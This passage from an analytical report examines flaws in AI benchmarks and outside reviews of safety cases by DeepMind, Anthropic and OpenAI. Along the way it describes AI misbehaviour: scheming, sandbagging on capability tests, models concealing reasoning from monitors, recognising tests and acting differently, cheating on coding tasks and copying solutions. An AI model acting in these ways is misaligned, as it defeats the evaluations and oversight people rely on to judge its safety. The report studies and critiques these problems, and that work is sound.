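| FrontierMath | all 350 problems | 147 | 42% | 42% of 350 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 286 flagged tasks | 249 | 87% | 34.1% of 731 |

The last column gives the faults found as a share of the whole benchmark, including items that checkers did not examine. SWE-bench Verified ranks second in the fourth column but third in the last. Quoting 59.4% as its error rate would be a serious mistake, because OpenAI examined only tasks that its model often failed, and unfair tests make failure more likely. The other 362 tasks probably contain fewer unfair tests, but they may contain more lenient ones, which help a model pass. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks they faulted, at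 least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Pro's 34.1% may also be too low. If a tenth of its 445 unflagged tasks were broken as well, the total would be about 40%.

The 29% figure for Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about the quality of its history or physics questions. Experts in those subjects might have written better or worse questions, and finding out would require checking a random sample from each subject.

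Models can pass some faulty tasks. By OpenAI's account, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed all 249 broken tasks could score at most 66%, so the top model must have passed some of them. Models passed some broken tasks because the tests were lenient, and may have cheated on others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

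### Which faults needed which knowledge

Domain specialists were important for checking the science questions. Checking one question about what snakeflies eat meant knowing that they never became established in New Zealand, which a chemist would have little reason to suspect. A general reviewer with a search engine might have found that too, given an hour instead of a few minutes. Identifying the FrontierMath errors also required people who could follow the mathematics, even if software first pointed them to likely errors.

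Finding most of the programming faults required careful engineers more than specialists in each project. Anyone who reads code can see that a test demands a name missing from the task description. But three engineers had approved each of these tasks in 2024, and engineers also found the faults in 2026. In the later reviews, there were more reviewers per task, and they had a list of tasks that a strong model kept failing. For SWE-bench Pro, they could also read the failed attempts. These cases are better evidence that reviewers need access to logs, as suggested earlier, than that they need to come from different disciplines.

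Some faults do take local knowledge to find. METR's maintainers knew their projects' conventions and could recognise a working solution that nobody would want to keep. In medicine, 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions. Mutisya and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that relying on physicians' opinions may build in regional habits. They also object that the benchmark covers neglected tropical diseases thinly and can conflict with local treatment guidelines. They think these problems are especially serious in Africa, and want scoring based on published clinical guidelines instead.

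Their objection is about whether the test suits local conditions, so there is no error rate to compare with the others. Advice to get a CT scan might deserve full marks in Toronto but be useless at a clinic a day's drive from the nearest scanner. Physicians from 60 countries would know this, but they may not have had a chance to say so if their job was to write criteria for individual conversations. Recruiting people with local knowledge helps only if somebody asks them whether the test suits the place they know.

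### Developers as auditors

OpenAI audited two benchmarks that rank its own models against its competitors'. According to METR, Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, so OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the second audit came out as OpenAI was releasing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own earlier mistakes. The outsider had similar complaints about SWE-bench Pro, which also makes it hard to dismiss the second audit as self-serving.

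A developer can bias a benchmark toward its own model by checking only the tasks that model failed, even if every task it removes is broken. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 tasks. Both solve the same 60, each solves ten that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 20. Half the tasks in each of these groups of failures are broken. If the first model's developer checks only its own model's failures, it will correctly remove 15 tasks, five of which the other model had solved. The first model then scores 70 out of 85, or 82%, and the second 65 out of 85, or 76%. OpenAI chose tasks by its own model's failures in the first audit, but it stopped using the benchmark instead of publishing corrected scores, so this bias did not affect a ranking.

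Developers are well placed to find faults because they have the models, the logs and the money for hundreds of hours of engineers' time. They are less suited to deciding which tasks to examine or remove. The benchmark's owner or a group that includes competitors could decide that instead, and competitors could check the evidence themselves when the tasks are public. FrontierMath's tasks are mostly private, which helps keep them out of training data but means outsiders have to rely on Epoch.

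Companies probably have the opposite incentive in tests for dangerous capabilities. A company wants a high programming score, so it has good reason to look for tests that wrongly fail its model. Larch's developer would prefer a low score on the virology questions, so if ten of the official answers were wrong and Larch had lost points for giving the right ones, nobody at the company would have a commercial reason to find out.

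## Case reports of outside reviews of safety evaluations

A developer has little commercial reason to look for mistakes that make its model seem safer than it is, so outsiders may have to find them. A few outside groups have published accounts of their attempts. Unlike the experiments with journal reviewers, these accounts are about AI evaluation itself, but nobody gave the same work to a differently composed team for comparison.

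### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, a structured argument that the model was safe enough for a stated use. The safety case addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances (for example, that it is running inside a test). DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming.

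*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* was written by the six people who reviewed the safety case, who came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. The project was their own idea, so DeepMind did not choose its reviewers. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team relied on published documents.

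The members began with shared training, reading about safety cases and Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking them. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author on the team, helped invent the method. For teams with newcomers, the members recommend a workshop with an outside expert and a practice run on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, so the trainees can compare results.

A week later, each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. The team advises that the leader, who should be the most experienced member, then sort these doubts and give people work that suits their backgrounds. Two members each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, looked for flaws in every step, and then criticised each other's lists of flaws. The group also brainstormed ways a model used inside Google could do serious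 damage and worked out four in detail.

Two members weighed DeepMind's test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the necessary stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it only 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks stealth, which is strong evidence that it does. But a capable model might recognise the tests and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that raises its failure rate to 60%, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and a failure is only weak evidence. The team published only verbal ratings, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that its results were not directly useful.

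The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. One was that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability, especially when nobody has ruled out sandbagging. Another was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing how it worked, although AI systems act faster than employees and may produce more than people can check. The third was that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the company's processes, as aviation and the nuclear industry have long accepted.

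### What the team found

Many of the objections were about what DeepMind had left vague. Its main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more than scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but the team couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The team also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.

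The most damaging objection was to the premise that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing such harm, so it would also stop a model without comparable skill. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the team found only a short argument by analogy. The team countered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

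CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half the team's threshold for severe harm. DeepMind might also reply that both were accidents, while its argument was about a model that deliberately causes harm. But the objection still holds, because a saboteur could make a harmful change look like a mistake.

The team thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. Scores on the Larch test were likewise weaker evidence about risk than about performance on the test itself.

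The team noted that DeepMind had given no description of the complete system, no targets for reducing risk and no systematic list of hazards. But it couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never produced these or had only left them out of the paper. Asking DeepMind might have settled this. The team says that with closer contact it could have rejected the safety case early on and asked for the missing material, instead of spending time on its own substitutes.

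The team's approach also made objections more likely. Its members set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one. Both choices are reasonable for a safety review but may be harsh on a research paper. Some findings are departures from the team's preferred format for safety cases, and these are less serious than a premise with almost no evidence behind it.

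The review is dated April 2026, ten months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, so it came too late to affect that model's release.

### Experience, pooling and diversity

The first individual readings are the most relevant to choosing reviewers. Once combined, the members' lists already included many of the concerns that the team later developed. Members with more experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance were better at spotting concerns this early. This seems to conflict with Callaham and Tercier's finding that credentials barely predict the quality of a journal review, but their journal had already stopped using its worst reviewers, while this team mixed specialists with people new to safety cases. The team's finding is also an impression of six people, without published figures.

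Pooling the lists would probably have helped any team, even one made up of six safety engineers. If each of six people has a 30% chance of noticing a concern, and their misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it.

Keeping the original lists also helped, because when the team went back to them at the end, it found several significant points that nobody had followed up. For example, DeepMind had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. It had also tested whether the model could scheme, but not whether it tended to. Dividing the work by expertise may have made such points easier to overlook, because nobody in particular was responsible for them.

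The team writes that it benefited from "diversity of experience, perspectives, and imagination". This is the team's own judgement, made without a comparison group. Six similar people, or two very experienced ones, might have found just as much. The diversity it describes was mainly disciplinary and institutional, and all six members had strong scientific and technical backgrounds.

The team could have used its own lists to check roughly whether differences in training helped, by recording who had raised each concern. Those differences would look useful if safety engineers had raised most of the objections about hazards, machine learning specialists had raised most of those about sandbagging, and few concerns had appeared on more than one list. If most concerns had appeared on four or five lists, a smaller team would probably have been enough.

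### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had far better access when it reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that two Claude models posed a very low risk of taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly, and METR did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR later published two more reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The table gives the date METR finished each review.

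| | October 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim under review | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research |
| Length of review | Ten weeks | Three weeks | Seven weeks |
| Unpublished material | Full report, sample data, written answers, one staff interview | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, details of follow-ups, monitoring results |
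| METR's verdict | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but called the report's evidence inadequate |
| Issues METR dropped after revisions | From 23 to 12 | 8 | 2, in anticipation of the revisions |

A small team within METR did each review. METR gave no details of any payment in the October or March reviews. Anthropic could check the reviews for confidential information before publication, and in 2026 it could also veto them, a right that METR wants to end. METR published all three, and Anthropic's checks led to only one change, to the wording of a minor issue in the March review.

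In the October review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the models and what it had seen them do. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It managed only one interview, with a volunteer, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test, but the procedure is good because it lets reviewers check a developer's statements without relying on the people who wrote them. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where reviewers still rely heavily on information from the company.

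One of the questions on the list led Anthropic to correct an error that readers could not have found from its report alone. Anthropic monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they act. If training has penalised reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on METR knowing why the question mattered and on Anthropic being willing to check its own answer.

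In March, METR objected mainly to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise many tests as artificial and behave differently in them. It also pointed to behaviour that Anthropic's tests hadn't caught. For example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had used different infrastructure and cheating checks for the two. METR was therefore both evaluator and reviewer. It could compare Anthropic's account with its own test results, but its reviewers may be slow to notice any weaknesses in those tests, so a second reviewer from another organisation would help.

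Reviewers can also learn about the general quality of a developer's work from faults that others find. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

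METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use this evidence, but a reviewer advising on whether to release a model will not have it. METR's agreement is therefore not a good guide to what it would have concluded before the release.

### A fault that METR missed and then found

The April review shows how much a reviewer's findings can depend on access. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought it could. Five had originally given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify.

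In March, METR objected that these conversations might have put pressure on the five, but it accepted that all of them had changed their answers. For the next review, it obtained the survey questions and more information about the conversations. It then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a "no". METR missed this fault in March and found it in April, so it had needed more information rather than a reviewer from another discipline.

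The survey questions had other problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so all fifteen people who chose it could have thought the probability was 40%. The questions also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which suggested the answer Anthropic expected. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

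METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any relevant field. Judged only by its verdict, this review would count as a third endorsement of Anthropic, but it is more useful to know that METR found the argument inadequate.

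Anthropic's argument assumed that AI would be able to automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it in depth, saying that it lacked the necessary expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. This is the clearest sign in these reviews that another discipline was needed, because the reviewers themselves identified a question they could not answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position could subcontract part of the work or join with others.

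Separate reviews can also fill such a gap. MCNAIR, for example, examined Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risk from a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It encouraged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with people and have others assess the risk independently. But if each reviewer covers only one field, an assumption that connects several fields, such as the one about AI research coming first, may still go unchecked.

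So far, Anthropic has mainly decided who reviews its reports. According to Anthropic, an April 2026 change to its safety policy allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the trust had not yet requested a review.

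### Reviews and tests involving OpenAI

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked outside reviewers to criticize its methods for testing the model's dangers. Because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, OpenAI had trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested those versions. According to the gpt-oss model card, the reviewers were METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers.

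The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Because OpenAI chose which recommendations to accept, the number it accepted doesn't show how many were right. The changes included adding a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols and replacing an outdated virology test. A biology specialist is well placed to suggest such changes, although a careful generalist might also have noticed that a test was out of date. The review took place early enough for OpenAI to run new tests, whereas the review of DeepMind's safety case came too late for that.

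In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

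This was evaluation rather than review, because neither company examined the other's tests or conclusions. It could still reveal problems that a developer's own tests had missed. Rivals also have the staff and equipment to do such work quickly, and a reason to look hard for problems. But each company knew that the other would publish results about its models, which may have encouraged restraint. Employees of competing AI companies also have similar training and methods, so they probably share more errors than one would expect of people with different employers.

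In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published findings on a July incident involving OpenAI's systems and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR described its work as a "brief independent investigation". Investigators look for the causes of a known failure, while safety case reviewers have to decide whether anything is wrong, so being good at one of these jobs is only weak evidence of being good at the other.

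### What these cases can and cannot show

These cases show that outside review is feasible. Six people working one day a week produced serious objections to a published safety case, and a small team with inside access produced a detailed review in three weeks. Reviewers could see the undefined terms and weak premises in the published argument, but finding the missing survey answer and the mistake about training required information that only the developer had.

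The cases can't show what share of the faults these reviewers found. The researchers in the *BMJ* trial had a list of all the errors, but nobody has one for a real safety case. Also, nobody has checked which objections were correct, except where the developer accepted them.

A second, separate review would help with the first problem. Suppose one team finds 20 real faults in a safety case and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it was equally likely to find each fault, it has found about half of all the faults, so there are about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If the teams tend to miss the same faults, more than five remain, which is a reason to choose teams that differ.

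METR and two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the same argument in Anthropic's pilot report. This came close to a comparison of outside and inside reviewers, except that Anthropic sent METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR had started. METR could make good use of the draft, but we can't tell which faults it would have found by itself.

These cases therefore can't show whether a different team would have done better or worse. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that even two similar teams could produce quite different lists. DeepMind's safety case is public, so researchers could give it to several uniform and several mixed teams without the company's permission. Specialists could then judge whether each objection is valid without knowing which team raised it.

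## Surveys and document studies of who takes part

Case reports describe a few reviews in detail, but they don't show who usually does this work. To find out, some researchers have read large numbers of published evaluations, and others have surveyed the people who run them. Most of the evidence is about evaluators rather than reviewers, because so few reviews of AI evaluations are public. It also can't show whether a different mix of people would do better.

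### What evaluation reports disclose about the people behind them

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Developers wrote 13 of them, and METR, Apollo Research and government institutes wrote the other seven. The paper scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The scores measured only what a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was, so a report that stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why would have received full marks for review.

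The table counts the reports that scored at least 1 on five of the nine points.

| Information in the report | Developers' reports (13) | Outside bodies' reports (7) |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | 13 | 7 |
| How they tested it | 13 | 7 |
| Who the auditors were | 8 | 4 |
| What access and resources the auditors had | 4 | 3 |
| How the auditors were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 3 | 0 |

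Twelve reports gave some information about the auditors' expertise, but only three, all developers' papers, described their backgrounds, such as their record of earlier evaluations. The last row overstates disclosure about the auditors, because the three reports that scored there tended to describe contracts with the people who took the tests for comparison. In the Larch case, this would be like disclosing what the twelve virologists earned but not who wrote the questions.

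None of the outside bodies scored anything on the last row, which is a little surprising because independence is much of what they offer. They may have assumed that readers already knew who they were. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed the missing detail to lack of time and to a belief that a good technical description is enough to show quality. Privacy could be another reason, though a report can describe a team's backgrounds as a group without naming anyone.

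Only six of the 20 reports mentioned any form of review, and four mentioned peer review or a quality check before publication. The average score for review was 1.10 out of 2, one of the higher ones, but it makes checking look much more common than it is because the category also includes summaries for non-specialists, definitions and contact details.

Staufer and colleagues chose the reports for their focus on leading models, so the results don't represent AI evaluation in general. The reports are also fairly old, and METR's later reviews of Anthropic disclosed more, at least about access. Still, the scores show why nobody can measure evaluators' diversity simply by counting. If three reports in 20 describe the auditors' backgrounds, readers can't use the other 17 to find out whether a biologist took part, let alone whether the team was mixed in age or nationality.

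Three of the interviewees said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their work. This is workable in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff between them for evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its US counterpart has far less. The specialists also focus on different things. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce uses methods that look inside a model. A developer that wanted two separate specialist reviews of a virology test might therefore struggle to find a second team that didn't share much of its training with the first. Relying on reputation also favours established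 evaluators, which probably makes it harder for a new group, or one outside the usual countries, to get its first commission.

Developers and outsiders also test for different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports released with models to 183 evaluations from after release, on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

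On social impacts, only developers can report with authority where their training data came from, what a model cost or who moderated its content, so adding more outside evaluators, however varied, would not fill gaps in this information. Interviews with developers indicated that they often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

### Contributing to a test and controlling it

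An author list doesn't show how much say each person had. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) try to establish this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on, including the terms on which others may use them.

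They also divide design authority by level. People with "framework authority" set the rules, such as what counts as harm, which automated judge does the scoring and how to analyse the results. People with "content authority" contribute tasks, data or languages under rules someone else has set. A Kenyan university that wrote 20 of the 200 Larch questions would have content authority. If it could also decide that a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer, it would have some framework authority. But if only the developer could run the questions, the university couldn't find out for itself how much that decision changed the score.

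Adan and colleagues applied this distinction to African projects that evaluated AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail, and identified 12 projects that met their criteria, which included good public documentation. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows who held each kind of authority and how independent the African participants were.

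| Project | Design | Infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in a joint multilingual test | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya in a joint test of AI agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Medical knowledge study by Georgia Tech and Google | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura, questions in six African languages | African team | Others | Partial |
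| AfroBench, tasks in 64 African languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench, tasks in 17 African languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Critique of HealthBench | African team | None used | Of the critique only |
| Review of AI in African universities | African team | None used | Of the analysis only |
| InkubaLM, a language model by Lelapa AI | African team | Partly African team | Partial |
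| Speech recognition study by Sunbird AI | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in Southern African tweets | African team | African team | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four projects "extractive collaboration", because African participants supplied labour, data or some of the design for tests that others controlled. In the ultrasound study, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria provided scans from 120 patients. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, while all the computation and analysis took place in Spain. The whole study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis.

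The label fits the Georgia Tech study less well, because it is hard to call the study a collaboration. Its knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries came from published literature and World Health Organization guidelines, and Adan and colleagues found no author at an African institution. One can reasonably object to that.

They call the next five projects "dependent innovation". The clearest example is Uhura, for which Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English-language tests and tried them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published independently, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access at any time.

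The last three projects are examples of "constrained independence", in which the team controls both the design and at least part of the infrastructure but is short of resources. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours on high-end processors, and a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for them. SAfriSenti had no outside funding. South African universities used their own computers and paid for cloud services, and native speakers volunteered to help label more than 115,000 tweets. These costs are tiny by the standards of AI research, so this kind of independence need not be expensive.

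### How far the African cases can be trusted

The main result is that control of the design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without computing power or model access could hardly have received the top rating. They call the result a documented pattern rather than a statistical finding, which seems right for twelve cases.

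The ratings also depend on a coding rule. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under its control. This is reasonable because a company could withdraw its credits from a team that embarrassed it, but grants run out too. If the researchers had coded grants as partial control, Sunbird AI would probably have joined Lelapa AI, which used free Microsoft credits, below the high independence rating, leaving SAfriSenti as the only project rated high.

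A bigger reservation is that all three teams in the last group had trained or adapted the models they tested. They were independent of suppliers, but they were not judging another company's product. Uhura tested other companies' products but relied on one of those companies for credits. So no African team in the sample ran its own tests on a leading commercial model without depending on a provider. Adan and colleagues note that independence from the developer is a further requirement when the evaluator and the developer are different bodies.

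The two projects that used no infrastructure are the closest to review in the sense used here. One was the Kenyan-led critique of HealthBench, which needed only published documents and clinical guidelines. Adan and colleagues count its independence as limited because the team could not build the alternative test it proposed. That limitation matters for an evaluator, but a reviewer's job is to find what is wrong with the existing test, which the Kenyan team could do without computing infrastructure. Lack of infrastructure is therefore less of a barrier to reviewing than to evaluating, though it still prevents some findings. METR, for example, could not have learned about the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey from published documents.

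### Three joint tests by government institutes

A shortage of money and computing power in Africa might explain most of these results. Adan and colleagues therefore also looked at joint tests by the members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, most of which are in rich countries. The network had published three such exercises by October 2026:

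- a pilot in November 2024, which tested the Llama 3.1 model on three benchmarks
- an exercise in February 2025 on safety in ten languages and on cybersecurity
- an exercise in July 2025 on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

Ten institutes took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join. This gives 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. The pilot's report names only its three leaders (the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore), so the pilot records for the other seven institutes are empty, leaving 22 that describe what an institute did.

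The table shows what each institute did. "Led" includes leading only part of an exercise, and "helped" means translation, annotation or analysis.

| Institute | Pilot (2024) | Languages and cybersecurity (February 2025) | AI agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
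| United States | Led, ran models | Helped | Did not take part |
| Japan | No record | Led, ran models | Helped |
| Australia | No record | Designed parts, ran models | Designed parts, ran models |
| France | No record | Designed parts | Designed parts, ran models |
| South Korea | No record | Helped | Designed parts, ran models |
| EU AI Office | No record | Helped | Helped, ran models |
| Kenya | No record | Helped | Designed parts |
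| Canada | No record | Helped | Helped |

Singapore and Britain led and ran models in every test. In the multilingual test, Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models on its own platform. It also wrote the guide for annotators, built the tool that calculated the results and led the analysis. The institutes had discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore turned them into working rules. This gave Singapore much more framework authority than the other members had.

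Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. In the multilingual test, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the section on that language. In the test of agents, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France was the only other institute to contribute new tasks without leading part of the exercise. Kenya also translated and annotated test data and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, and its staff co-authored both papers. However, Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading any part of it, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

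Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. It translated and annotated test data in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped with the cybersecurity work, but there is no record of it running a model in either exercise. Canada is rich, so national income doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the third exercise, by contrast, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed, which didn't happen in any of the African projects.

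The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role. Translating Farsi well is a useful contribution, and an institute with a small staff might choose it over running software that Singapore has already set up. The lack of a recorded model run in one exercise also doesn't show that an institute couldn't have done one. Japan has no recorded runs in the exercise on agents, but it was evidently able to run models, since it helped to lead the multilingual exercise and ran its own tests. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, as Adan and colleagues point out.

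### Scoring in the languages of the other participants

The joint tests used language models to score many of the answers, and human annotators checked them. In the multilingual exercise, the model's scores differed from the annotators' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In the exercise on agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

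Errors of this size can make a score almost useless. Suppose annotators would call 10% of a model's answers unsafe, and the automated judge mislabels 30% of the safe answers and 30% of the unsafe ones. It will then label 34% of the answers unsafe (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3). A second model that is three times as unsafe, at 30%, would get 42%. The scores would make the first model look much less safe than it is and understate the difference between the two.

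Adan and colleagues note that the institutes with the most control supplied the scoring tools, which worked worst in the languages of the institutes with the least control. Kenya had no say over the scoring rules, and no Indian institute belonged to the network, although Telugu and Hindi were among the languages tested. The people best placed to notice the errors therefore had the least power to correct the tools. Adan and colleagues add that they can't show from their records that the distribution of authority caused the errors.

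The multilingual exercise gives a further reason to doubt it. Japan was one of the leaders, but that did not protect it from bad scoring: the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), ahead of Telugu (15.0%). A simpler explanation may be that the judges are weak in some languages, in which case a Kenyan institute with full control would have had the same trouble with the same judge. But it might have noticed sooner, and could have decided to rely on human annotators for Kiswahili.

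Two of the three joint exercises are also among the twelve African cases because Kenya took part in them. The second part of the study therefore extends the first and does not test it independently. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they agreed on their roles, which should help show whether those roles reflected choice or constraint.

In the meantime, they propose conditions that anyone could check against a published report. Each participant should lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring, and should have direct access to the models. Organisers should also test automated judges separately in each language. The case for testing the judges is strong whatever one's view of authority, because a bad judge makes the results wrong for everyone.

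### What practitioners want

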